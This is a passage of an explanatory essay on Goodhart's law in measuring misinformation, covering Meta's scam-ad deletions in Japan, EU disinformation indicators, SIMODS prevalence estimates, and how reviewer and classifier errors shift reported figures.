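# Goodhart's law and the measurement of public accuracy and misinformation

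## What is measured, who sets the targets, and Goodhart's law

Public accuracy is the extent to which people's factual beliefs are true. Nobody can measure it directly, because that would take a list of everything people believe and a reliable verdict on each item. Platforms, regulators, fact-checkers, health agencies and schools therefore rely on proxies, which are measurable quantities that stand in for the goal. Typical proxies are the share of what people see online that is false, the number of claims that fact-checkers have reviewed, and the share of survey questions that people answer correctly. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a proxy tends to stop reflecting the goal once someone tries to change the proxy. A score for public accuracy can then improve without the public becoming better informed.

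Something close to this happened in Japan in 2024. Regulators were unhappy about scam ads on Facebook and Instagram, and they checked on progress by searching the Ad Library, a public database of ads on platforms owned by Meta, including these two. According to Carrier Management (2025), which reprinted a Reuters investigation of internal Meta documents, the company responded by identifying the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan searched for most often in the library. Staff then ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted ads that looked fraudulent, which they called managing "prevalence perception". Within a few months, a memo recorded fewer than 100 such ads in a week, and none on the last four days. A legislator from the ruling party told the press that fraudulent ads were already decreasing, and Japan did not introduce the identity checks on advertisers that Meta had feared.

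Deleting the ads removed them from the platforms as well as the library, so it spared some users some scams. Meta's spokesman told Reuters that fewer scam ads in the library means fewer on the platform. That would follow if staff had searched for ads at random, but they searched where they expected regulators to look, and a scam with a less famous face or different wording could be missed. Finding no scams in those searches is therefore only weak evidence about what a Facebook user in Osaka saw, and it doesn't show whether that user could recognise a scam.

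### Exposure, activity and knowledge

Misinformation is false or misleading content, whatever the poster's motive. Disinformation is misinformation that someone spreads on purpose, to deceive or to profit. The distinction matters a good deal in law but less in measurement, because coders can seldom tell the motive from the post.

Measures of exposure estimate how much of this material reaches people. The standard one is prevalence, which is the share of content views, or of a sample of posts weighted by views, that reviewers judge to be misinformation or to break a rule. Views matter because a false post that nobody sees does little harm. Prevalence does not measure belief, so it counts a view of a false post the same way whether or not the viewer believes it.

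Measures of activity add up what institutions do: claims checked, posts labelled, notes shown, accounts removed. They are easy to collect but only distantly related to the goal of public accuracy. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Twitter kept removing vaccine misinformation and accounts that spread it. Yet *Explaining Twitter's inability to effectively moderate content during the COVID-19 pandemic* reports that several clusters of vaccine-sceptical accounts went on to produce a larger share of all tweets about vaccines and to spread further than before. Several of these accounts were also affected by a separate purge of 70,000 accounts in January 2021, which targeted the QAnon conspiracy theory. Afterwards the targeted accounts posted less, but their posts became more viral and lower in quality. Activity measures can also understate success. *COVID-19 Vaccine Fact-Checking Posts on Facebook*,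 a study of American health pages, found that fact-checks made up a steadily falling share of their vaccine posts. Other vaccine posts may have grown faster, or there may have been less misinformation left to check. In the second case, a funder who took the decline as a lack of effort would be penalising success.

The closest measure of public accuracy is a knowledge score, the share of factual survey questions that respondents answer correctly. Its coverage is weak because a dozen questions have to represent many thousands of beliefs, and somebody has to choose those questions.

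### Who answers to these numbers

The most formal targets come from the EU's Code of Conduct on Disinformation, a voluntary agreement whose signatories include Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok, as well as fact-checkers, researchers, civil society groups and advertising industry representatives. Since 1 July 2025 it has been part of the framework of the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms. According to the European Commission's *Code of Conduct on Disinformation* (2026), services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU report every six months on what they have done under the Code, other signatories report once a year, and independent auditors check adherence annually. The Commission also uses the Code as a benchmark when deciding whether a platform has complied with Article 35 of the Act, which covers mitigating systemic risks. The first reports under this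 arrangement appeared in March 2026 and covered the second half of 2025.

*Structural Indicators of the Code of Practice on Disinformation* (Nenadić, Brogi and colleagues, 2024) points out that signing the Code does not by itself prove compliance with the Act. But a good report helps show compliance, which gives platforms a reason to care about the figures in it. On 3 December 2026 the Commission preliminarily found Meta in breach of the Act over its handling of scam ads, and Meta could face a heavy fine, according to AsiaOne's *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026).

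The Code uses two classes of indicator. Service-level indicators, which the platforms report themselves, measure the results of each signatory's policies. Structural indicators are supposed to measure whether the Code as a whole reduces disinformation, in the EU and in each member state. The Commission asked for both in 2021 because the original 2018 code had no measurable objectives. Nenadić and colleagues, writing for the European Digital Media Observatory, an EU-funded body, proposed a minimum set of four structural indicators: the prevalence of disinformation, its sources, its audience, and collaboration and investment in fact-checking. To measure prevalence, they wanted researchers to randomly sample about 10,000 views per country. They also wanted each platform to hand over its top 500 or so pieces of disinformation, with the platform deciding what counts as disinformation.

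Exposure and activity are both in that minimum set. Knowledge is not. The nearest thing to it, an indicator of "users' resilience" that would test panels of citizens on their ability to spot false information, sits in a longer list that the group thought needed more work. So the measure closest to the goal is also the one that European policy has developed least. (The first attempts to measure prevalence across platforms have results of their own, which belong with the details of how such figures are built.)

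Other institutions face a similar but looser pressure. Fact-checking organisations depend on grants and on contracts with platforms, and must show their funders results. Health agencies want to report that more people know a vaccine is safe after a campaign than before it. Schools are judged on test results, and in several American states teachers and principals altered students' scores once educators' careers depended on them.

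### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

Goodhart was writing about the control of money, for which the British authorities adopted a new approach in 1971. Goodhart (1984), in *Problems of Monetary Management*, a reprint of his 1975 paper, describes the experience of running the new system as "troublesome and at times unhappy". Central banks in several countries had picked monetary quantities that moved reliably with inflation and made them targets. Thomas and Uminsky (2020) explain in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* that in most cases the relationship then broke down. Goodhart's formulation, which Goodhart (2006) repeats, is that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it "for control purposes".

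*What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) explains that the regularities Goodhart had in mind were real, not spurious correlations. They depended on the institutions in place when economists collected the data, and the policy changed how those institutions behaved. The same could hold for misinformation. Its prevalence may have tracked public accuracy quite well in years when no regulator was looking at it, but that would not settle how well it tracks accuracy now.

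The American psychologist Donald Campbell reached a similar conclusion about social statistics, arguably before Goodhart. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes his law in full. Under Campbell's law, the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the stronger the "corruption pressures" on the indicator and the more likely it is to corrupt the process it was meant to monitor. Goodhart's version covers only the first effect. The second is arguably worse, because a fact-checking desk that focuses on raising its count of fact-checks ends up with worse fact-checking as well as a misleading number.

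The best-known wording of Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ..." comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, according to *Goodhart's Law*, FORRT's glossary entry for researchers. Strathern was writing about the audit of British universities, in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), and was building on an earlier essay by Keith Hoskin, according to McIntyre (2000). Her wording is a little too strong, because many targets remain tolerable measures for years. It also doesn't explain why a measure gets worse when it becomes a target, and the remedy depends on the cause.

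### Four ways the link can fail

Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as occurring when optimisation causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. Here the term also covers a weakening of that relationship, which is enough to cause problems. They distinguish four mechanisms, which often occur together.

Regressional Goodhart needs no bad behaviour from anyone. Suppose a ministry surveys factual knowledge in every region, and write each region's score as

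M = G + ξ

where G is the true level of public accuracy and ξ is error: the luck of who picked up the phone, or which questions happened to suit local experience. Picking the regions with the highest M picks regions with high G, and it also picks regions with lucky errors. If G and ξ are independent and normally distributed, and the error averages zero, the best estimate of the truth is

expected G = average + λ × (M − average), with λ = Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(ξ)).

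If half the variance in the score is signal and half is noise, λ is one half, and a region that scores 10 points above the average is expected to be only 5 points above it in truth. The correlation between score and truth is then about 0.71, which most social scientists would consider good. Even at a correlation of 0.9, λ is 0.81, and the region's expected true lead is about 8 points.

If a region scored 10 points below average and then received an information campaign, its score in the next year's survey, with new measurement errors, should be about 5 points higher even if the campaign did nothing. Manheim and Garrabrant call this the most fundamental of the Goodhart effects, since any inexact measure will produce it.

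The size of the effect depends on how the errors are distributed. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, start from the same equation and examine the correlation between M and G among only the top scorers as the cut-off rises. With normally distributed errors, it falls towards zero, but extremely slowly. When very large errors are much more common than a normal curve allows (a power law with a thicker tail than that of the goal), the correlation among the top scorers turns negative, because cases far above the cut-off owe their scores almost entirely to error, while those just above it probably have some real merit. They call it "weak" Goodhart when pushing further on the measure is useless and "strong" Goodhart when it is harmful. Their rule of thumb for the thick-tailed case is to select no more narrowly than the top 49% when the correlation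 between measure and goal is 0.9, and no more narrowly than the top 14% when it is 0.99. In a knowledge survey, sampling luck might shift a region's score by 3 points, while a leaked questionnaire might shift it by 40. If leaks happen at all, they are most likely to be found among the top-scoring regions.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when a proxy moves outside the range in which anyone has checked that it tracks the goal. A platform that cuts prevalence from 8% to 3% by removing plain falsehoods probably leaves its users better off. To get from 3% to nearly nothing, it also has to remove disputed and half-right posts, and some true ones that merely sound wrong. Prevalence then keeps falling, but public accuracy may fall with it.

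Causal Goodhart occurs when someone acts on a metric that correlates with the goal but does not cause it. Countries with a well-funded press might have both more fact-checks and better-informed citizens, because the press produces both. A foundation that notices the correlation and pays for each fact-check will get more fact-checks. But it has not changed the press, so there is no reason to expect citizens to know more.

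Adversarial Goodhart involves a second party with its own aims. In the example of Meta's searches in Japan, the regulator chose a test, and the company learned what it was and worked to improve the result because it wanted to avoid costly identity checks on advertisers. Manheim and Garrabrant use a separate term, the cobra effect, for cases where the regulator offers a reward that creates the second party's motive. The name comes from the (possibly legendary) bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed cobras. Similarly, paying fact-checkers for each rumour they debunk would encourage them to debunk rumours that nobody had heard.

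### Telling gaming from improvement

Gaming means raising a score in a way that does not serve the goal, whether or not anyone intends to deceive. A suspiciously good score often has another explanation, even when gaming is the tempting one.

Sometimes an apparent change is only sampling error. A survey of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 3 points either way, so a rise of 2 points between two such surveys could easily be due to chance. The proposed European sample of 10,000 views would have a margin of a little over 0.4 points if the true prevalence were 5% and each view were an independent draw. However, a larger sample does not reduce errors that reviewers make consistently.

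Sometimes a figure changes because the method of measurement has changed. Meta set its Ad Library to show only active ads by default, so search results no longer include ads the company has already blocked. This is a defensible way to run a library, but a search now finds fewer scams than the same search did before the change, even if users see the same ads. Researchers can compare the two figures only by recomputing the old one under the new rule.

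Measured improvements are sometimes real. Taiwan made platforms verify all advertisers, and its digital ministry told Reuters that stricter rules had cut investment scam ads by 96% and impersonation scam ads by 94%. The ministry had an interest in its policy looking good, but Meta, which had resisted such rules, also found in internal tests that verification reduced scam ads, by as much as 29%. The ministry's and Meta's figures cover different things, and the size of the improvement is uncertain. But scam ads in Taiwan probably did fall, since two parties with opposite interests both measured a drop. The number worldwide may not have fallen, because the documents reporting Meta's tests also show its systems redirecting the blocked ads to users in other countries.

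The general test is whether an audit measure moves as well. An audit measure is a second, independent measure of the same goal that nobody is rewarded for moving. Researchers provided one almost by accident in the 2000s, when they asked patients at English hospitals about waiting times in emergency departments. The government had set targets for these times, and official figures showed that 90% of patients were seen within four hours, but 69% of the patients asked said that they had been. According to Thomas and Uminsky, hospitals' responses to the targets included keeping patients queuing in ambulances, cancelling operations to free staff for the emergency room, and putting stretchers in hallways and calling them beds.

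A gap of 21 points at one moment is only suggestive, since patients can misremember how long they waited. Stronger evidence would be the official figure rising year after year while patients' answers stayed the same. Poor memory would then be an unlikely explanation, because patients' recall would have to worsen each year by just enough to hide a real improvement.

In the Japanese case, a suitable audit measure would have been a random sample of the ads that users in Japan actually saw, or a survey of fraud victims. Meta's spokesman also told Reuters that user reports of scams had fallen 50% over a year. That figure deserves some weight, but Meta collects those reports, had set itself targets for reducing scams, and controls how easy it is to file a report. Police records in Singapore are closer to what the test requires. In February 2024 they showed that more than 90% of the country's social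 media fraud victims had encountered the fraud on Facebook or Instagram.

A rise in the main score while the audit measure stays flat does not prove gaming. The audit measure might be too noisy to detect a small real gain, or the rise might come from chance variation in the sample or a change of method. Repeating the measurement helps rule out chance, and recomputing old figures with the new method helps rule out a change of method. Gaming becomes a serious explanation when the rise survives both checks and the audit measure still has not moved, even though it is precise enough to have shown a gain of that size.

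## Misinformation prevalence: how the figure is built and how it can be moved

Anyone reporting a prevalence figure has to decide which views to sample, which posts count as bad, and how to deal with reviewers' mistakes. Meta and SIMODS, a European research project, have made these decisions so differently that their results can't be compared. The headline figures in Meta's latest report are between 0.07% and 0.21%, while SIMODS puts misinformation on TikTok at 25%. These are fractions of different things, so both could be right.

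### Meta's method

Meta samples views, not posts. A view happens when a post appears on someone's screen, or when someone clicks to enlarge a photo or video. According to Meta's *Prevalence*, the company's public account of its method, it draws a sample of views from across Facebook or Instagram, and reviewers examine the whole post behind each view, even if the user saw only part of it. They label the post as violating or not violating under Meta's own rules. Then

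prevalence = estimated views of violating content / estimated views of all content.

A figure of 0.18% to 0.20% for adult nudity would mean that 18 to 20 of every 10,000 views showed a post that broke the nudity rule. The range is a 95% confidence interval, which accounts for sampling error.

Violations are rare, so a simple random sample would consist almost entirely of harmless posts. For some kinds of violation, Meta therefore samples more heavily where it expects to find them, for example in Groups if they are more common there than in the main feed. It then has to give those views less weight in the total, or the figure would come out too high. If the sample still contains too few violations, Meta publishes only an upper limit, such as "no more than 4 views in 10,000". Two people may label the same post, and a third settles any disagreement.

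The sample comes from parts of the platforms that account for more than 90% of views, and excludes private conversations on Messenger and Instagram Direct. So if a platform moved a false rumour from the public feed into private messages, the measured prevalence of misinformation would fall even if just as many people read the rumour. Nothing suggests that Meta has tried this, but no one could detect it from the figure.

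Ernst & Young has audited the process. According to Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls* (2022), the auditors found the metrics fairly stated but warned that other acceptable techniques could give materially different results. An audit like this checks whether a company followed its own method, not whether the method measures what the public cares about.

### Why Meta has no figure for misinformation

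Meta apparently does not publish a prevalence figure for misinformation. Axios' *The mismeasure of misinformation* (2021) pointed out that Facebook had a dozen prevalence categories, including nudity and bullying, but none for misinformation. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), which covers the first half of 2026, gives figures for nudity and violent content among its key findings, but none for misinformation.

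Meta argues in its *Misinformation* policy that there is "no way to articulate a comprehensive list of what is prohibited", because facts change and people have different information. Reviewers can compare a photo with a rule about nudity, but they have no equivalent rule for deciding whether a post about the economy is misleading.

This is a reasonable argument against a single figure for all misinformation, but a much weaker one against a narrower figure. The same policy lists false claims that Meta removes, such as claims that vaccines cause autism or that an election is on a different date. Meta could count views of those claims the way it counts views of nudity.

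Meta also seems to have passed up a chance to find out how much COVID-19 misinformation its users saw. Early in the pandemic, data scientists at Facebook asked executives for staff to measure this, which they expected to take perhaps a year or more, according to The New York Times' *White House Dispute Exposes Facebook Blind Spot on Misinformation* (2021). Two people at the meeting told the newspaper that the executives never approved the resources and never explained why. When the White House demanded data in 2021, Facebook answered with a measure of its own activity, saying it had removed more than 18 million pieces of COVID-19 misinformation. A spokeswoman said that vaccine misinformation had "no standard definition" and that true stories could also put people off vaccines, so the company preferred to measure whether its users accepted vaccines.

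Because Facebook didn't measure exposure to misinformation, the public was left with a count of removals, and 18 million removals are compatible with almost any level of exposure. This wasn't gaming, since there was no score to raise. The only estimate of exposure Facebook had offered came a week after the 2016 election, when Mark Zuckerberg said false news made up "less than 1 percent" of content. The company did not explain how it arrived at that figure, even when reporters pressed it.

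### The SIMODS method

SIMODS (Structural Indicators to Monitor Online Disinformation Scientifically) tries to measure prevalence from outside the platforms. Science Feedback, a fact-checking organisation, leads it together with other fact-checkers and the Universitat Oberta de Catalunya. The project covers six platforms in France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain.

An earlier pilot in 2023 by the company TrustLab measured what the company called discoverability, which is the share of misinformation in the results of searches for keywords related to disinformation. This shows what people find if they look for false content, but not how much of it reaches everyone else. The Japanese regulators' searches of Meta's Ad Library were a similar measure.

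SIMODS also starts from searches but adds several steps, which Science Feedback's *Measuring the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* describes. Fact-checkers first drew up about 100 keywords in each language on five topics: the war in Ukraine, climate change, health, migration and national politics. Half were neutral ("Zelensky", "migrants"), and the rest were either ambiguous ("vaccine side effects") or typical of misinformation ("climate scam"). The researchers had asked all six platforms for a random sample, but only LinkedIn supplied one. On the other five, they collected millions of posts that matched the keywords. A language model then filtered out celebrity gossip, sport and other irrelevant material.

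From what remained, the team drew 500 posts per platform and country, with each post's chance of selection proportional to its views. A video with a million views was 100 times as likely to enter the sample as one with 10,000. This weighting makes the sample of search results resemble what people watch. It also limits the distortion if a platform's search tool hides dubious posts, because a very popular one would still have a good chance of selection.

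Finally, one fact-checker in each country labelled all the posts, and a second independently labelled 100 of the 500 for each platform. The two then discussed their disagreements and settled on a label. A post counts as misinformation if it states or clearly implies a verifiably false or misleading claim that may cause public harm. Other posts are credible, unverifiable (mostly opinion), borderline or abusive. Borderline content feeds a misleading narrative without stating an outright falsehood, and abusive content includes hate speech and spam. Irrelevant and deleted posts drop out. The formula is

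prevalence = misinformation / (misinformation + credible + unverifiable).

This fraction excludes borderline and abusive posts entirely. Science Feedback reports a second figure, for "problematic" content, which includes these posts in both the numerator and the denominator.

### What SIMODS found

The first wave covered posts from 17 March to 13 April 2025. The second, reported in Science Feedback's *Second Measurement of the State of Online Disinformation in Europe*, covered October 2025. The table gives percentages with 95% confidence intervals, which account for sample size and disagreement between fact-checkers.

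| Platform | Misinformation, spring 2025 | Misinformation, October 2025 | "Problematic", spring 2025 | "Problematic", October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 20.2 (17.7–22.6) | 25.0 (22.6–27.5) | 34.1 (31.7–36.5) | 43.2 (40.6–45.9) |
| Facebook | 13.4 (11.5–15.4) | 14.9 (13.2–16.8) | 26.8 (24.3–29.1) | 33.6 (31.5–35.9) |
| YouTube | 8.5 (6.9–10.2) | 12.3 (10.6–13.9) | 22.4 (20.0–24.5) | 27.0 (24.9–29.2) |
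| X | 10.6 (9.0–12.2) | 10.6 (9.0–12.2) | 32.0 (29.9–34.1) | 31.8 (29.7–33.9) |
| Instagram | 8.0 (6.4–9.4) | 7.7 (6.5–9.2) | 18.8 (16.8–20.9) | 16.2 (14.4–17.9) |
| LinkedIn | 2.3 (1.3–3.2) | 1.0 (0.5–1.5) | 7.5 (6.0–9.2) | 4.1 (3.1–5.2) |

The percentages in the table describe only posts on the five selected topics, which the researchers picked partly because they attract misinformation. Most of what people watch on TikTok is probably about something else, so the table doesn't show that a quarter of everything on TikTok is false. If these topics made up 5% of a user's viewing, misinformation on them would be about 1.25% of everything the user saw. Misinformation on other subjects would add to that figure.

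Between the two waves, the misinformation figures rose most on TikTok and YouTube. These are also the two platforms where data collection changed, because both gave the researchers access to their programming interfaces in time for the second wave. Science Feedback mentions that making the results comparable took additional effort. The rise could still be genuine, since problematic content also increased sharply on Facebook, where data collection did not change in a similar way. Separating the two explanations would require collecting the same month's posts by both methods.

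Science Feedback also argues that the similarity of the two waves confirms that it is measuring structural features of the platforms and "not noise". This is a fair argument about random error, but a method with a constant bias would also give similar results twice, so the similarity can't show that the measured prevalence is right.

### Labels and denominators

The SIMODS formula is simple enough to show how someone could move the figure it produces. There seems to be no documented case of anyone deliberately moving a misinformation figure. Meta's deletions in Japan come closest, but they concerned scam ads. The rest of this section is therefore mostly about how the figure could be moved.

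Suppose that fact-checkers label 60 posts as misinformation, 200 as credible and 180 as unverifiable. Prevalence is 60/440, or 13.6%. If they relabel 20 of the 60 as borderline, and borderline posts are excluded from both the numerator and the denominator, prevalence falls to 40/420, or 9.5%. Adding 200 credible posts to the original sample instead lowers it to 60/640, or 9.4%. Either change cuts the figure by almost a third, even though all 60 posts are still online.

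The second change may be a real improvement, since people might well end up better informed if a platform showed them more reliable news. But the same 200 posts could also enter the sample because somebody added a few neutral keywords to the search list, and then users would have seen nothing new.

Publishing the "problematic" figure as well guards against one of these methods, because moving posts from misinformation to borderline leaves that figure unchanged. It doesn't help if reviewers reclassify false posts as opinion. Moving the 20 posts to unverifiable lowers the misinformation figure to 40/440, or 9.1%, and the problematic share falls too.

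In the real data, the figure depends heavily on the definition used. In October 2025, 10.6% of the X posts were misinformation but 31.8% were problematic. X did better than Facebook and YouTube on the first measure, but on the second it did worse than YouTube and was not significantly different from Facebook. A regulator who sets a target has to choose between these measures, and neither is obviously correct. The wider one includes hate speech, which can be harmful without being false, while the narrower one leaves out posts that mislead people without making a false claim.

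Even when the labels are fixed, the prevalence figure depends on the choice of denominator. Amarasinghe, Romano and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Estimation of Mis/Disinformation Prevalence on Social Media*, reanalysed the first-wave data and got 20.1% for TikTok using the project's formula. Dividing the same number of false posts by all the posts the fact-checkers had looked at gave 11.2%. Both are honest answers, but a press officer for the platform would probably cite the lower figure and a campaigner the higher one.

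### Keywords matter more than disagreement

Amarasinghe and colleagues found that the choice of keywords creates considerably more uncertainty in estimates of misinformation prevalence than disagreement among fact-checkers about what is false.

To test how much the estimate depended on the choice of keywords, the researchers drew a new list at random from the original, with some words repeated and others left out. They recalculated prevalence from the posts those words had retrieved, and repeated this hundreds of times. The 95% interval widened from 17.9–22.6% to 12.6–25.5% for TikTok, and from 6.5–8.8% to 4.5–16.7% for posts in Slovak. They could run this test properly only for TikTok, X and YouTube, where they knew which keywords had retrieved which posts, so the narrower intervals for Facebook and Instagram are weak evidence that those estimates are more precise.

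To test the labels, the researchers used the posts that both a junior and a senior fact-checker had examined. They measured how often review changed the junior's first label, then simulated the same rate of correction across the posts that only the junior had seen. This barely widened the intervals but raised the estimates on all six platforms. The estimate for YouTube rose from 6.8% to 8.3%, and the estimate for Facebook posts in French rose from 16.0% to 21.3%. These increases suggest that junior fact-checkers working alone miss more misinformation than they wrongly flag.

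Labelling errors push the figure in a consistent direction, and a second reviewer can correct for them. Keyword choice gives whoever designs the study much more freedom to change the figure. Without mislabelling any posts, they could choose words from the same list to get a figure for TikTok close to 13% or one of 25%, depending on whether they wanted it low or high.

Fact-checkers choose the keywords for SIMODS, and their work looks more necessary when prevalence is high. This is a conflict of interest, but there is no sign that they acted on it, and they kept the same balance of neutral and loaded terms in both waves. Platforms have the opposite incentive. The project doesn't publish its full keyword list but gives it to researchers on request. A platform that obtained the list could clean up the matching posts, as Meta did with searches in Japan. Because the figure is weighted by views,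 the platform would have to remove posts that many people were seeing in order to lower it, so this kind of gaming would do some good.

Some of the keyword error should cancel out between two waves that used the same or very similar lists, so SIMODS is probably better for detecting changes in the level of misinformation on a platform than for establishing the level itself.

### Errors by reviewers

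Meta doesn't depend on keywords, since it can sample its own views. But its figures are so small that reviewers' mistakes matter a great deal. Let p be the true share of views that show violating content. Sensitivity is the share of violating posts that reviewers correctly flag, and specificity is the share of harmless posts that they correctly pass. Then

measured prevalence = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity).

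The measured figure is the sum of the violating content that reviewers catch and the harmless content that they flag by mistake. Suppose true prevalence is 2% and sensitivity is 90%. With a specificity of 99%, the measured figure is 1.8% + 0.98% = 2.78%. If specificity rises to 99.9%, it becomes 1.8% + 0.098%, or about 1.90%. The reported figure falls by almost a third even though users saw the same posts.

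When 2% of posts violate the rules, harmless posts outnumber violating ones by 49 to 1, so even a tiny error rate among the harmless posts adds many false positives to the count. The problem gets worse as true prevalence falls. If it is 0.1%, about the level Meta reports for nudity, a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.9% give a measured prevalence of 0.19%, and more than half of the posts counted as violating are harmless.

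Anyone who knows the two error rates can work backwards:

p = (measured + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Both measured figures in the first example then give the correct 2%. Amarasinghe and colleagues did something similar when they corrected the junior fact-checkers' labels. Meta acknowledges that labelling mistakes could affect its figures but does not give the error rates in its account of the method.

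Changes in labelling have moved Meta's published figures several times. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* (2024) attributed a rise in violent content on Facebook to better training for the people who label samples, rather than to an increase in such content. In August 2025, Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) reported that nudity on Instagram "appeared to increase" because measurement had improved, with "no actual increase in views". Four months later, Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) recorded rises in nudity and violent content on both platforms, and in bullying on Facebook, "largely due to" changes in reviewers' training and workflow. This happened again in Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), where nudity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%.

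That last change is large. If it came entirely from reviewers catching more real violations, earlier reviews had missed about a third of the violations that the retrained reviewers found. If the retrained reviewers also flagged more innocent posts, the old figure was too low by less than that. Meta's explanation doesn't distinguish between these two possibilities.

These changes don't look like gaming, because all of them, including retraining reviewers to find more violations, made Meta's figures worse. Meta has also admitted to real increases. In the second quarter of 2025, it said that violent content on Facebook had risen because of its efforts to remove fewer posts by mistake.

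Outsiders have to take Meta's word for which changes are real. In the last quarter of 2025, when new labelling practices pushed up the figure for nudity on Instagram, the figure for violent content on Facebook fell from 0.19–0.20% to 0.15–0.16%, and Meta credited its detection technology. That may be right, but outsiders would need the earlier quarter's sample, relabelled by the retrained reviewers, to check. According to its *Corrections and adjustments* log, last updated in October 2024, Meta has previously revised a figure, changing violent content on Facebook for the third quarter of 2020 from 0.05–0.06% to about 0.07%.

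The rules can change as well as the reviewers. Meta relaxed its hate speech policies in January 2025. Its next report, *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), described the prevalence of violating content as "largely unchanged for most problem areas". But posts that no longer break a rule are no longer counted, so the figure could stay stable while users saw more of what the old rules prohibited. The report also recorded increases in violent content and bullying on Facebook, as Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* noted. Meta had presented the new policy as a way to allow more speech, and there is no evidence that it changed the rules for the sake of the figure, but looser rules affect the figure whatever the motive.

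### When one classifier both removes and measures

Platforms remove much of their violating content with classifiers, which are programs that sort posts into categories. They could also use classifiers to label the prevalence sample, which would be cheap and perhaps more accurate than human labelling. But if the same classifier were used for both removal and labelling, it would tend to miss the same violating posts in the sample that it had failed to remove, and the prevalence figure would be too low.

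Take 10,000 views, of which 200 (2%) would show violating content. A classifier catches 80% of these, so the platform blocks 160 and lets 40 through. Users now see 9,840 views, and 40 of them, or 0.41%, are violating. In general, the share that remains is

p(1 − s) / (1 − ps),

where s is the share caught. (This ignores harmless posts removed by mistake, which would change the result only slightly.) The platform then samples from the 9,840 views and asks the same classifier to label them. It finds nothing. Every post it can recognise as violating has already gone, and the 40 that remain are exactly the ones it can't recognise. Reported prevalence is zero.

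If a company used the same classifier to remove violations and to measure what remained, measured prevalence would be zero even if the classifier caught only 10% of violations and 1.8% of views were still of violating content. The figure would no longer reflect how much violating content people see. This could happen without dishonesty, since an engineer might reasonably use the company's best classifier for both jobs.

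A platform that used two different classifiers would report a figure in between. If the measuring classifier detects a share r of the violations the other missed, the reported figure is r × 0.41%. If their errors were unrelated and each had a sensitivity of 80%, the figure would be 0.33%. But classifiers trained on similar data tend to make similar mistakes. If r were 20%, the platform would report 0.08%. It could therefore lower its reported figure by making the two classifiers more alike.

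In March 2026, Meta announced that it was using AI to help measure the prevalence of violating content and that its next reports would reflect this. In the next report, Meta said the prevalence of nudity on Facebook had fallen from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08% between the end of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026. It attributed the fall to large language models it had deployed to "close enforcement gaps".

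The fall may still be real. Meta has not said which models measure prevalence, and they may well be separate from the ones that remove posts, or work alongside human reviewers. Better enforcement should reduce prevalence. The same report also recorded an increase in violent content, which the measuring models would have been less likely to detect if they missed the same posts as the removal models. But outsiders couldn't tell a real fall from one produced by shared errors. Meta could settle the matter by having people label a random sample of views without seeing how the models classified them, and publishing the result next to the official figure.

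### Asking users what they saw

Another way to check a prevalence figure is to ask people about their own experience. Meta did this in the summer of 2021, in a survey of almost 240,000 Instagram users run by Arturo Béjar, who had led the company's work on online safety and later became a whistleblower. *7 Ways Meta is Harming Kids*, an analysis by the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate, reports that 30.3% of users said they had seen misinformation in the previous seven days, and 25.3% said they had witnessed hate. Shortly afterwards, a Meta executive announced that the prevalence of hate speech on Facebook was 0.05%.

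CCDH treats the contrast as evidence that prevalence is a misleading metric, but the figures are less contradictory than they look because one is a share of people over a week and the other is a share of views. If 0.05% of views show hate speech, and these views are spread evenly, someone who sees 583 posts in a week, or about 83 a day, has a 25.3% chance of seeing hate speech at least once. That many posts is not unusual. The figures come from different platforms, but both could be accurate even for a single platform.

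The definitions also differ. In a presentation that later became a court exhibit, Meta (2024) contrasted Béjar's survey with another of its surveys, which covers experiences that violate its policies. Béjar's was meant to capture other bad experiences as well. In written testimony to Congress, Béjar argued that the real problem was Meta's narrow definition of prevalence, which addresses only "a fraction of a percent" of the harm that people experience. This criticism holds even after accounting for the arithmetic, because Meta's figure excludes content that distresses or misleads people without breaking a rule, however large the sample.

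Meta does not seem to have answered the survey's findings directly, and it did not dispute the 30.3% figure in either of two related statements. It concedes in general terms that a small prevalence figure can still mean a large impact, because the total number of views is so large. In a 2026 child-safety case, its lawyer told the court that Meta had repeatedly warned parents and teenagers that harmful content gets past its safeguards, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta Says Child Safety Isn’t Guaranteed in New Mexico AG’s Trial* (2026).

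There is no official prevalence figure for misinformation to compare with the survey, and the survey result is hard to interpret. Some of those users will have called true posts misinformation because they disagreed with them. More importantly, people who believed a false post would not have reported seeing misinformation. If Instagram's users became worse at recognising falsehoods, the survey figure would go down.

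## Counting fact-checks and labels

A fact-check count measures activity by adding up claims checked, posts labelled or notes shown. It takes almost no effort to produce, because a platform logs every label it applies and a fact-checking organisation knows how many articles it has published.

Each label adds one to the count, though it may change many beliefs or none. Martel and Rand (2024), in *Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers*, pooled 21 experiments with 14,133 participants and found that warning labels reduced belief in false headlines by 27.6% on average. Suppose a million people see a false post and 300,000 of them would believe it without a label. At that average rate, a label that is there from the start would prevent about 83,000 false beliefs, while one added after 80% of the views would prevent about 17,000. If nobody would have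 believed the post anyway, the label prevents none.

### What platforms report in Europe

The EU's Code asks platforms for figures on how they use fact-checks. The table's Facebook figures come from the European Commission for 2023, from Brussels Signal's *Big Tech deboosted millions of posts during EU elections* (2024), from Meta's report for late 2024, and from Meta's *Report March 2026* (2026). Meta rounds them all down.

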